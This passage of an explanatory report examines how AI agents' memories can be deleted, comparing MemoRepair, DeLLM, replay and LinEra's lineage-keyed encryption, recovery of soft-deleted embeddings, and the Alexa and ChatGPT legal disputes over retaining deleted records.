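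The simplest system could not delete anything and stored the request to forget like any other message, so "Forget that Ruth has multiple sclerosis" becomes one more record of her illness. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) reports what may be the same effect in a model that kept its whole conversation in context. After users asked GPT-5 nano to forget a set of facts, its accuracy on questions about them rose from 89 to 95 percent, possibly because the requests had just repeated them.

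Each delete button in a commercial assistant removes only some copies of the information. In Ohrimenko's examples, Microsoft's Copilot kept using a fact after the user removed it from the saved memories, because the fact was still in the chat history. Google's Gemini let the user delete individual messages but kept its own replies, which revealed the same information. Ding and colleagues note that ChatGPT handles deletion separately for saved memories, chats, files and connected apps.

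### MemoRepair: withdraw everything, then rebuild

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a way of clearing out derived memories without permanently losing all of them. Their system keeps a graph in which an arrow from one item to another means that the agent used the first to make the second. If F is the set of deleted records, the system follows the arrows to find

C(F) = F and everything reachable from F.

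It immediately blocks the agent from using anything in C(F). It then works out which blocked items it could rebuild from the records that remain. For the assistant, it might write a new summary from that day's other messages, and then a new profile entry from that summary. Each replacement must pass a set of checks before the agent can use it.

Rebuilding everything would be expensive, so MemoRepair chooses which items are worth the effort. It gives each item i a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ, and selects the set that maximizes

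the sum of (wᵢ − λcᵢ),

where a higher λ puts more weight on saving money. An item can be in the set only if every other rebuilt item it needs is there too, so the system can't restore the profile entry without the summary. A standard graph algorithm finds the best set exactly.

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records of agents using tools and carrying out long tasks. The tests covered deletions, corrections and changes to the tools' interfaces. With six existing memory systems, between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of the affected items were still in use afterwards, compared with none for MemoRepair. It restored more than 90 percent of the items that repairing everything would have restored, using 57 to 76 percent of the resources.

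The zero comes entirely from blocking the affected items, so an operator could get the same result by deleting them all and rebuilding nothing. MemoRepair's advantage is that it also restores some items. After a deletion, it restored only 22.4 percent of the potentially repairable items in the tool-use records and 5.1 percent in the long tasks, because most of the others needed the deleted record. On the team's measure of usefulness, which penalizes missing and outdated items, the agent lost 1.60 points in the tool-use test, compared with 1.96 if the operator rebuilt nothing. A stronger reason to block before rebuilding is that otherwise the agent can go on using Ruth's diagnosis until the rebuilding is finished.

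### Tracking which messages depended on which

A conversation has a similar structure even if the agent never writes a summary. Suppose the assistant answers the manager's message with "I'll keep Tuesdays free for Ruth's treatment", and uses that reply in May to answer a question about staffing. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, treats a message as dependent on everything that was in the context window when the model wrote it. The set to delete with message m is

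Dep(m) = m, together with Dep(m′) for every reply m′ whose context contained m.

This rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether m actually influenced a reply, but it can delete far too much. Chat systems commonly include the previous exchange in the context, which links each reply to the one before it, so deleting one message would mean deleting everything after it. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the current question.

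Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on two small OpenAI models, using 100 invented people, each described in ten statements. After deletion, the models correctly answered 2.5 percent of the questions about deleted facts, close to the 1 to 1.7 percent they answered correctly with no memory. Models with an ordinary memory that were asked to forget still answered at least 96 percent. With DeLLM, the models also answered every question about the facts they were supposed to keep. In a test with 20 of these people, deleting messages by similarity alone removed as much as DeLLM only when it deleted so many messages that the model could answer just 25.8 percent of the questions about the other facts.

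DeLLM shows the model less of the conversation, which can lower its accuracy. On one set of conversations, accuracy before any deletion was 79 percent with GPT-4.1 nano, compared with 84 percent when the model had the whole history, and 69 percent with GPT-5 nano, compared with 76 percent. On a larger collection of facts, the model was more accurate with DeLLM than with the full history, probably because there was less irrelevant text to distract it.

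These tests did not include agents that write summaries. Ohrimenko suggests adding each summary to the graph as a message derived from its sources, then rewriting it if the user deletes one of those sources. However, a summary of a month depends on everything said that month, and so does any reply that uses the summary. A firm that wants precise deletion would do better to have its assistant write many short summaries than a few long ones.

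### What goes wrong when lineage is incomplete

MemoRepair and DeLLM can only delete what they can reach through the links in their graphs. If the assistant wrote Ruth's profile entry from the summary but the system failed to record the link, the entry stays in use, and so does everything the assistant later made from it. Zhao and colleagues measured this by randomly removing links before a repair.

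The results closely match a simple model in which the system loses each of the n links between an item and the deleted record with probability p, and finds the item only if it still has all of them. The share of items it misses is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column uses n = 19, chosen to fit the measurements.

| Links missing | Affected items still in use | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
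| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

In this test, even a system that recorded 99 percent of its links left more than a sixth of the affected items in use. Losses can build up in the same way in real chains shorter than 19 steps.

Ordinary software changes can break the links. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent memory in which the step for combining similar notes rebuilt each note's metadata from a fixed list of fields, silently discarding any information about a note's origin that was not on the list. The developers found the problem and now run an automatic test to check that this information survives.

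Some links never enter the graph because a person made them. If the manager writes in May that "Ruth's infusions have moved to Thursdays", DeLLM does not connect this to the earlier message, because the manager wrote it and the assistant did not derive it. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) points out that rebuilding the memory doesn't help here, because the system reads the later message again and puts the information back.

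Even perfect lineage tracking leaves behind evidence that arrived independently. Ruth's neurology appointments, for example, would stay in the assistant's calendar. For each of 456 personal facts, *MemCut* (2026) deleted the message that disclosed the fact and everything derived from that message. Between 85 and 99 percent of the facts could still be recovered from the rest of the memory, because almost all the supporting evidence was in other sessions. The accuracy of the assistants' own answers fell by 12 to 50 points, which made the deletion look more successful.

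### The email that has already gone

An operator could return the whole agent to an earlier state instead of tracing individual copies. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) restore the agent to a point just before the unwanted message arrived, then rerun it from there without the message. If the message arrived at step τ of T, this takes T − τ + 1 steps. Forgetting a message from a few minutes ago takes few steps, but forgetting the March message in June means replaying three months of work.

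Replay can remove effects that a word search would miss. When Yao and colleagues removed a revoked preference only from the source text, the agent still acted on it in 80 percent of episodes, without ever mentioning it.

But replay is exact only if the agent has done nothing irreversible outside the system since the message arrived. The replayed assistant would never have told the client about Ruth's treatment, but the client would still have the email. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, warns that agents can disclose stored information this way in the emails and documents they produce for users. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, use encryption to make every derived copy unreadable, including leftovers on disk, but they acknowledge that no storage scheme can recover what someone copied out before the deletion request.

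The diagnosis can also return to the assistant's memory through a reply to the email. If the client writes "I hope Ruth's treatment is going well", the assistant may store the reply as a new record with no recorded connection to the March message. To catch this, the system has to include outgoing emails in its graph and link each reply to the email it answers. The same links would show the operator everyone who received the diagnosis, so the manager can warn Ruth and ask the client to delete the email.

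## LinEra: encrypting memories so that deletion reaches every copy

Suppose the operator has found and deleted every summary that mentions Ruth's diagnosis. The assistant can no longer retrieve them, but their text and embeddings may still be on the disk, and last night's backup has another copy. Anyone who steals the disk or restores the backup can read them. In November 2026, Ameur and colleagues released LinEra, which encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of the memories it came from. Destroying one key makes every copy of a message and everything derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups.

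### Why a deleted embedding stays on the disk

A vector database runs a retrieval index. Most vector databases arrange embeddings in an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) graph, which links each embedding to some of its nearest neighbors. A search moves from neighbor to neighbor until it gets as close as it can to the question. Removing an embedding breaks the routes that run through it, and repairing them is slow. Databases therefore usually use soft deletion, which leaves the embedding in place but marks it as deleted and skips it in search results.

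How long it stays there depends on the product. According to its *Optimizer* guide, Qdrant cleans up a block of storage once the block has at least 1,000 entries and more than 20 percent of them are marked as deleted. A block of 10,000 memories can therefore hold 2,000 deleted ones, although Qdrant also drops them if it rebuilds the block for another reason. With the settings in Weaviate's *Vector index* documentation, a cleanup starts every 300 seconds. Pinecone writes a new file for each change and removes the old ones later. When a customer deletes a whole index, Pinecone keeps the data recoverable for 30 days in case the deletion was an accident.

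*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, June 2026) showed that someone with access to the files can recover deleted embeddings in the meantime. The team stored 5,000 Wikipedia articles in ChromaDB, another vector database, and deleted 500. ChromaDB stopped returning the 500, but its index file had not changed, and the team read all of their embeddings out of it. FAISS, a widely used search library, offers no way to delete from this type of index. The team could not read Weaviate's files, but inferred that deleted embeddings also persist there, since disk use grew after the deletion. This is weak evidence, given Weaviate's regular cleanup.

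The team used Vec2Text to turn the embeddings back into text. The model generates a candidate text, compares that text's embedding with the stolen one, and revises the text to bring the two embeddings closer.

| Deleted items | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 46.4% of places, 25.5% of people's names |
| 1,000 invented clinical records | 65.0% of first names, 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth |
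| 1,000 simulated patient histories (Synthea) | All ages and genders |
| 158 photographs of faces | 99% matched to the right person |
| 100 real intensive-care notes (MIMIC-III) | Almost nothing |

The reconstructed texts were rough. The Wikipedia articles scored only 0.207 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording survives in order. But some details can only have come from the deleted embeddings. The team picked 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered at least one of those names or places from nine of them. The attack on faces compared each deleted embedding with those of other photographs of the same people, and didn't reconstruct any pictures. Vec2Text seems to have failed on real medical notes because it was trained on ordinary prose. Further training on medical text raised the score from about 0.005 to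 0.077, and a decoding method that compares several candidate wordings then raised it to 0.232 on the records the team retained.

An attacker might therefore learn Ruth's diagnosis from a deleted embedding, but Vec2Text would probably get the digits of the door code wrong. An attacker who can guess the wording can instead embed many versions of the sentence and see which is closest to the deleted embedding. Ameur and colleagues tested this on 35 planted secrets, mostly door codes and similar numbers, by ranking each true sentence against 99 decoys with other numbers and names. The true sentence ranked first for 26 of the 35 soft-deleted secrets.

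Rebuilding the index removes deleted embeddings from the current file but not from earlier backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues reconstructed text from a backup just as well. Deletion can also leave a fainter trace in search results. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) detected a deletion with 61.1 percent accuracy by comparing results before and after it, but this did not recover the record's content.

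### Deleted text in mem0's history table

The text of a memory can also survive deletion. Mem0 is an open-source library that gives agents an external memory. Ameur and colleagues found that when version 2.2.1 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table. Yet according to Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely*, deleting memories "Satisfies user erasure (GDPR/CCPA)", a reference to European and Californian privacy law.

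In one test, mem0 wrote 11 memories from six messages containing three secrets, including a door code. Searching for each secret's topic and deleting every match removed three memories. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, yet all three secrets were still in the database files. In a longer test with 60 messages, six secrets remained in the history database after mem0 had deleted 20 memories.

An operator who knows about the history table can clear it, but mem0 keeps the table in SQLite, a common database format that by default leaves the contents of deleted rows in the file until something overwrites them. In another of the team's tests, all 35 planted secrets were still in the raw bytes of a SQLite file after ordinary deletion.

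### Making one key unlock the next

When an operator can't overwrite every copy of some data, the usual remedy is to encrypt the data and later destroy the key. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting a user's embeddings when a deletion request arrives and then discarding the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and reduced recovery to zero, but it can't protect copies made before the encryption.

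Encrypting each memory as soon as the agent writes it solves that problem. But if every memory has an independent key, destroying the key to the manager's message leaves the summary readable. LinEra avoids this by making the summary's key depend on the message's key.

Each memory gets a random tag t, which need not be secret. The system also keeps one secret, S, and a function F that turns S and a tag into a key. A message from a user has the key F(S, t). If the agent wrote a memory from earlier memories, called its parents, LinEra computes the key by mixing the parents' keys with F(S, t), using a one-way function H. Let a be the manager's message about Ruth, b another message from the same day, r the summary of that day, and w the profile entry that the assistant wrote from the summary. Their keys are

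k(a) = F(S, tₐ)

k(b) = F(S, t_b)

k(r) = H(k(a), k(b), F(S, tᵣ))

k(w) = H(k(r), F(S, t_w)).

If the system can no longer compute k(a), it can't compute k(r), and without k(r) it can't compute k(w). The summary and the profile entry become unreadable without anyone having to find them. Backups contain only encrypted copies, so those become unreadable too. Message b stays readable. Because each derived memory also has its own term F(S, t), the operator can delete a mistaken summary without losing the messages it was made from.

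The system must lose k(a) while keeping every other key that comes from S. LinEra does this with a puncturable pseudorandom function, which lets the system replace S with a new secret that still produces every key except k(a). S is the top of a tree, and a hash function that is infeasible to reverse turns each value into two values below it.

With tags of three binary digits, the bottom of the tree has eight values, one for each tag from 000 to 111. Suppose message a has the tag 010. The path to its value runs from S to 0, then 01, then 010. To forget the message, the system stores the values beside that path, which are 1, 00 and 011, and discards everything on it. From 1 it can compute the values of the four tags that begin with 1, and from 00 the values of 000 and 001. It already has the value of 011, so it can still get the value of every tag except 010.

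LinEra's real tags have 32 binary digits, so each deletion adds at most 32 stored values. After 100 deletions the secret took up about 95 kilobytes. The system can shrink it by re-encrypting everything under a new S, which took a minute for a million items.

Embeddings must be encrypted too, because they contain information about the text. LinEra encrypts them in groups, using a key made from the keys of all the memories in the group. When the operator deletes one of those memories, LinEra decrypts the group, destroys the memory's key, and encrypts the remaining embeddings with a new group key. Old copies of the group are then unreadable.

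Ameur and colleagues prove that this protects deleted memories from an attacker who has every encrypted file ever written and the current secret. After about a billion deletions, an attacker who made 2⁶⁴ guesses at each of the two hash functions would have an advantage over chance below 2⁻¹⁵⁵, unless the cipher is weak.

The proof assumes that the attacker never obtains an earlier version of S, so the operator must keep S out of ordinary backups and destroy each old version beyond recovery. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that a key deleted from a SQLite database can remain recoverable, like any other deleted row. Ameur and colleagues suggest storing S in dedicated security hardware. Once the old versions are gone, the deletion is permanent, so an operator who wants a grace period like Pinecone's, or is legally required to keep a record, has to delay destroying the key.

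### The sound lineage rule

This protection covers only memories whose parents the system has recorded correctly. LinEra uses what Ameur and colleagues call the sound lineage rule, under which a memory's parents are all the items whose text was in the model's context when it wrote that memory. These include new messages, recent conversation and any older memories that the search step retrieved.

Ohrimenko's DeLLM follows the same rule without encryption. It also lets an operator mark deleted messages as unavailable instead of erasing them, which keeps them away from the model but not from someone who steals the disk.

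A short result called the context-confinement lemma justifies the rule. For a message s, let C(s) contain s and everything derived from it, directly or through other memories. By the lemma, everything outside C(s) is independent of s if the messages are statistically independent of one another and what the model writes depends only on its context, its weights and chance.

The proof goes through the items in the order in which they arrived or the agent wrote them. Any message other than s is independent of s by assumption. Suppose the agent wrote a memory d that is outside C(s). None of d's parents are in C(s), because otherwise d would be too. Under the sound rule, the parents are everything the model was given when it wrote d, so the model was given only earlier items outside C(s), which are independent of s by the previous steps. The weights and chance do not depend on s either, so d is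 independent of s.

The argument for removable storage depends on the operator finding everything that would have been different without the message, and C(s) is large enough to include all of it. The proof seems to leave a small gap, because it takes the contents of each context as given, while the search step compares all stored embeddings, including those derived from s, to choose what to retrieve. Whether a memory falls outside C(s) can therefore depend slightly on what s contained.

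### The attack on ten conversations

Ameur and colleagues tested LinEra on LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations between two people. Its ten conversations contain 272 sessions and 5,953 turns (individual messages). The team added 71 secrets, such as a new door code paired with the invented name of a building manager. After each session, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, read the conversation and three related older memories, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts. In a second version, the model received only four turns at a time and no older memories.

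The team then deleted the 71 messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker every file and the current secret keys. The attacker could search readable memories or the files' raw bytes for the secret, compare embeddings with decoys, or look for a readable derived memory that mentioned the secret's topic.

| Deletion method | Secrets exposed, whole sessions | Secrets exposed, four turns at a time |
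|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 | 70 |
| Separate key for each memory | 67 | 69 |
| LinEra, three likeliest parents only | 13 | 0 |
| LinEra, sound rule | 0 | 0 |

These counts include cases in which the attacker learned only the topic, such as that somebody had a new door code. But with separate keys and whole sessions, the attacker could read the exact secret in a derived memory for 60 of the 71. Encryption had removed the traces in deleted rows and old embeddings, so the main remaining leak was the model's own copies.

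The third row shows why the sound rule has to include everything in the context. In that version, LinEra recorded as parents only the three context items whose embeddings were closest to the new memory. This missed some messages that the model had used in a summary, and 13 topics stayed readable. Ameur and colleagues rightly advise against claiming that this version erases derived data.

The proof predicts the zeros in the last row, so the test mainly checks that the software works as designed. The test also suggests that the problem may not go away with better models. The smallest model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, copied 14 of 35 secrets exactly into a derived memory, while the largest, with 7 billion, copied 60 of 71.

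### How much else disappears

The sound rule also deletes memories that have nothing to do with the secret. If the message about Ruth was in the model's context when it wrote a note about printer paper, LinEra makes the note unreadable too. How often this happens depends on f, the number of original turns behind a memory, including turns that reached it through older summaries. Ameur and colleagues call this number the memory's fan-in.

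Suppose users ask to forget each turn with probability p, independently of the others. A memory survives only if all f of its turns survive, which has probability

(1 − p)ᶠ.

At p = 1 percent, about 4 percent of memories written from four turns disappear. For memories written from 100 turns, the share rises to about 63 percent.

The measured losses were close to the formula's predictions. When the 7-billion-parameter model processed four turns at a time, each memory depended on 3.8 turns on average, and deleting a random 1 percent of turns erased 3.8 percent of memories. When it processed whole sessions and older summaries, the average rose to 181.5 turns, and the same request erased 73.0 percent. Putting 181.5 into the formula gives 84 percent, which is too high because memories from early in a conversation depend on far fewer turns. Applying the formula to each memory and averaging the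 results gives 77.2 percent.

The team also varied how much text it gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using two conversations. The answer score measures how many words the agent's answers share with the correct answers.

| Text the model saw | Average turns behind a memory | Predicted loss at 1% | Measured loss at 1% | Model calls | Answer score before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 2.0 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 409 | 23.5 |
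| 4 turns | 3.8 | 3.7% | 3.9% | 214 | 24.1 |
| 8 turns | 7.0 | 6.8% | 7.0% | 116 | 20.7 |
| 16 turns | 11.7 | 11.0% | 12.0% | 70 | 18.2 |
| Whole session and older memories | 126.2 | 67.3% | 64.4% | 38 | 12.9 |

Writing memories from short excerpts improved answers, perhaps because a small model leaves out too much when it summarizes a whole session. The larger model also did better with four turns, scoring 31.8 compared with 27.8. But the system has to call the model more often, and a model that sees four turns at a time cannot record a pattern that emerges over a month.

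Short excerpts also increase the need for LinEra, because they led the larger model to copy 68 of the 71 secrets exactly, compared with 60 without them. An operator who used short excerpts to improve answers but relied on ordinary deletion would leave more secrets in the agent's notes.

Mem0 was not designed for this kind of deletion. According to its *SDK & Tools* release notes, the library shows the model a rolling window of ten recent messages when it writes memories. Under the sound rule, all ten become parents of whatever the model writes next. When Ameur and colleagues connected LinEra to mem0 and deleted the messages containing secrets, the attacker found nothing, but only one of 11 memories survived in the short test and three of 130 in the long one.

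### Writing the lost memories again

The operator can recover much of the lost information through re-derivation. For each session that lost memories, the same model writes new ones from the messages and memories that remain. It writes the note about printer paper again, without the message about Ruth among the note's parents. Since the model receives only surviving items, the lemma applies to the new memories too.

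When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote memories from whole sessions, forgetting 1 percent of turns cut the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the memories of 169 sessions took 19 minutes on one GPU and restored the score to 27.9. Forgetting 10 percent of turns left no derived memories and a score of 2.0. Rewriting the memories of all 272 sessions raised it to 27.3. When the model wrote memories from four turns at a time, forgetting 1 percent lowered the score only from 31.8 to 30.7, and full recovery required rewriting the memories of just 57 excerpts. All these scores exclude questions that depended on the deleted turns.

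Re-derivation requires the operator to have kept the original messages, because an agent that stores only its own summaries would have nothing to rewrite them from. Keeping the messages also reduces the loss in retrieval before any memories are rewritten. In tests with the smallest model, an agent that could search only derived memories found something from the right session for 63.2 percent of questions before deletion and 18.9 percent after forgetting 1 percent of turns. When it could also search the original messages, these figures were 79.5 and 70.2 percent.

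The encryption itself adds little delay. In a store of a million items whose memories came directly from messages, a deletion took about 9 milliseconds. Search took about a third of a second because the prototype scans every embedding. Deletion takes longer when summaries build on older summaries. With 100,000 items arranged that way, a typical message had about 13,000 descendants, and deleting it took 60 milliseconds.

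### What LinEra cannot erase

Ameur and colleagues name three limits that apply to any storage scheme: deletion can't reach what someone copied out before the request, what other sources repeat, or what the model's weights already contain. The lemma assumes that messages are independent, so it doesn't cover related records such as Ruth's neurology appointments, which stay readable in the calendar.

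LinEra leaves the links between memories unencrypted because it needs them to compute the keys. Someone who steals the disk can therefore see that a deleted message existed, when it arrived and how many memories came from it. Encryption also can't protect text in the computer's working memory at the moment of deletion.

The sound rule works only if LinEra can track everything in the model's context. If the assistant opens the staff rota with a tool that bypasses the memory system and then writes a note about Ruth, LinEra does not record the rota as a parent of the note. The note would stay readable even after the operator destroyed the key to every message that mentioned her illness.

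## Alexa recordings and ChatGPT logs: when an operator keeps deletable records

LinEra and the other systems described so far help only if the operator wants to delete a record and is allowed to. In two US legal cases, users asked operators to delete ordinary stored records, rather than facts in a model's weights, and the operators kept them. According to the US government, Amazon kept transcripts of what people said to Alexa, its voice assistant, and used them to improve the product. OpenAI kept deleted ChatGPT conversations because a court ordered it to.

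### What Amazon told Alexa users and what it kept

The government sued Amazon on May 31, 2023. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that Amazon misled users about deletion and broke the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which lets parents have a child's data deleted. Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

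Alexa saved each request as an audio file and a written transcript, and kept both indefinitely by default. Amazon told users they could delete their recordings one by one, all at once or automatically. But until mid-2019, a deletion request removed only the audio. Amazon kept the transcripts in other data stores and could keep using them to improve its products. Users had no reason to suspect this, because the text disappeared from the screen along with the play button. Amazon stored children's transcripts with identifiers linked to their accounts, according to guidance from the FTC, the consumer protection agency that brought the case to the Justice Department.

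If a manager had told Alexa about Ruth's illness and then deleted the recording, Amazon could still have kept a transcript with the words "Ruth has multiple sclerosis". That text would be at least as useful to an office assistant as the audio.

Amazon also told Alexa app users that they could delete their location history, but some of it was in secondary storage that deletion requests did not reach. Amazon discovered this in February 2018, wrongly marked it as fixed in October, and took corrective action only in September 2019. It then found more deletion errors on five occasions, the last in early 2022. This looks more like a failure to keep track of copies than a decision to retain them. But employees regularly used the data to improve Alexa, and Amazon had not told the affected users by the time of the lawsuit.

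Amazon said it kept children's recordings to respond to their requests, to let parents review them, and to improve speech recognition. The government replied that responding to a request takes a few seconds and that the other two purposes don't require keeping recordings forever. The government did not say how long would be reasonable. Amazon could benefit from a large collection, because children speak differently from adults and more than 800,000 of them had their own Alexa profiles.

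### What the Alexa order says about data and models

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington approved the settlement on July 19, 2023, and Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty. The court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to delete voice and location data when users ask. Amazon must also delete a child's data once their profile has been inactive for 18 months, unless a parent wants to keep it.

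The order bars Amazon from later using deleted information to create or improve a "data product", a term that covers models and anything inferred from the data. But it does not limit the use of data products Amazon made before the deletion. If Amazon trained a speech model on a child's recording in March and the parents had it deleted in June, Amazon could keep using the model. The order also does not say whether Amazon may train its next model from the old one's weights, which would preserve the recording's influence without using the recording itself.

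The same exception applies to derived data. If Amazon had inferred from some recordings that someone in the household was ill, the order would let it keep using that inference after deleting the recordings, although other laws might not. Chen and colleagues found the same gap in agents' summaries. When the FTC announced the case, Samuel Levine, the head of its consumer protection bureau, said that companies may not keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms." The order bars Amazon from further training on deleted data but lets it keep using the results of earlier training.

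The order's definition of voice information also leaves out messages that a user sent to someone else through Alexa, and records that nobody could reasonably link to other personal information. A transcript that mentions "Ruth" without a surname might therefore fall outside the order once Amazon had separated it from the manager's account.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A company facing a lawsuit in the United States must stop its routine deletion of relevant documents, a duty known as a litigation hold or legal hold. The New York Times sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, for training its models on Times articles and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers, and other publishers brought similar cases. Users' conversation logs could show how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles.

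In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all its logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused at first, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. If it couldn't, she wanted to know the legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI did not say whether it would preserve those chats without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on May 13, required OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

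According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and developers who used OpenAI's API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with a zero data retention agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI does not store.

Normally, when a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their account immediately, and OpenAI erases it from its systems within 30 days. Under the order, deleted chats still disappeared from users' accounts, but OpenAI kept copies in a separate system. It said that only a small legal and security team could open these copies, and only to meet legal obligations.

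If OpenAI followed this description, a legal hold can prevent deletion without preventing revocation. An operator can move Ruth's record to storage the assistant cannot search, so the assistant can no longer use it. But the record still exists, and a court might later order the operator to hand it over.

### Evidence against the expectation of erasure

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations, and that nothing suggested the deleted ones were different or would help the case. In its letter, it wrote that the order made it disregard commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and institutions (OpenAI, 2025). In a later objection, it called the order unprecedented and said no evidence justified it (OpenAI, 2025).

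Wang, in a second *Order* (2025), rejected the request on May 16. She returned to an example she had raised in January, of a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If many users did this, the remaining logs would give a misleading picture. Suppose users deleted a tenth of all chats, and 2 percent of the deleted ones reproduced an article, compared with 0.1 percent of the rest. The true rate would be

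0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%,

nearly three times what the surviving logs show.

Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang said at a May 27 hearing that the order was "not forever". District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he said it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

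That inference is plausible for some users, but people also delete chats about their health, their work or their families, and the order required OpenAI to keep those too. Wang had invited proposals for testing whether the deleted chats differed, and she later ordered OpenAI to examine a sample. Testing a sample could settle the question while exposing far fewer people, but the findings are blacked out in the filing that describes the results.

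### How the duty ended and what the court ordered next

OpenAI's general duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. The two sides agreed to this in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9, from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to a list of mostly news-related websites, wherever the users were.

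On October 22, OpenAI said that it was still storing some data from April to September 2025. The data probably starts in April because of OpenAI's 30-day delay in erasing deleted chats, which means that chats deleted in late April would still have been on its systems when the order came in May. OpenAI may therefore still have a chat about Ruth that a manager in Chicago deleted in June 2025, but it should have erased the chat if the manager was in London.

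OpenAI said it would not give these deleted chats to the Times or the court "at this time". But in November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce 20 million other chats with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026. Stein considered users' privacy interests sincere but adequately protected by the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Stein also noted that users had "voluntarily submitted" their conversations. That point does not apply to someone like Ruth, whose diagnosis reached the assistant through her manager.

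That month, Ars Technica reported that the publishers wanted OpenAI to keep preserving deleted and temporary chats, and wanted to know whether it could recover logs it had already erased. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

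The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting too much. In a motion for sanctions filed on July 9, 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations after the Times sued and continued deleting logs after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chats in the sample because it had deleted the originals. They also say it took no steps to comply with the order. That can't be true of all the logs, because the agreement the publishers signed in October 2025 refers to separate tables that OpenAI created in response to the order. Much of the testimony they rely on is blacked out, so outsiders can't judge whether the claim is true of some logs.

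OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*). In August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). The litigation was still pending in late November (Weld, *Dems Say DOJ Flouted Procedure With OpenAI MDL Letter*, 2026), with no reported ruling on the motion.

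### Ability, permission, duty and incentive

Removable storage makes it possible for an operator to delete a record, but whether it does also depends on what the law permits, what the operator has promised or must do, and what it stands to gain.

| Records | Able to delete? | Allowed to delete? | Reason it had to delete | Operator's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa transcripts, until mid-2019 | Yes | Yes | Its promises, and COPPA for children | Keep them to improve Alexa |
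| Alexa app locations, 2018 to early 2022 | Not reliably | Yes | Its promises | Keep them to improve Alexa |
| ChatGPT chats that users deleted, May to September 2025 | Yes | No, for the products covered | Its promises, and possibly privacy laws | Delete them, if they contained evidence against it |

A better deletion system would have helped mainly with the location data. Amazon could already have deleted the transcripts, and OpenAI would have had to keep users' chats and any encryption keys needed to read them, even if they were easy to erase.

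A small firm can face the same conflict. If Ruth sued her employer for discrimination, the firm would have to preserve its assistant's notes about her illness, even if she had earlier asked it to delete them. She might want them kept as evidence.

The API customers with zero data retention avoided the order because OpenAI had no stored records to preserve. But an assistant with no stored records can't remember the door code the next day. A firm could keep the assistant's memory on its own computers and use OpenAI only to generate answers. The firm would then control deletion, but it would also bear any legal duty to preserve those memories.

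### How an outsider could check

Users can't confirm a deletion by looking at the app. The Alexa transcripts no longer appeared in the app, but according to the government's complaint, consumers had no way to find out whether Amazon had fully carried out their deletion requests. Asking an assistant about a deleted fact is a better test, but it detects only copies that the assistant can retrieve.

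The Alexa order gives the government stronger ways to check compliance. For ten years, a vice president must certify each year that Amazon is complying, and Amazon must keep records of deletion requests and how it responded. Government staff can also demand documents, interview willing employees and pose as customers. Staff posing as customers would not have found the transcripts, because they would have seen the same empty screen as other customers. Documents and interviews are more useful, as long as the employees know where all the copies are.

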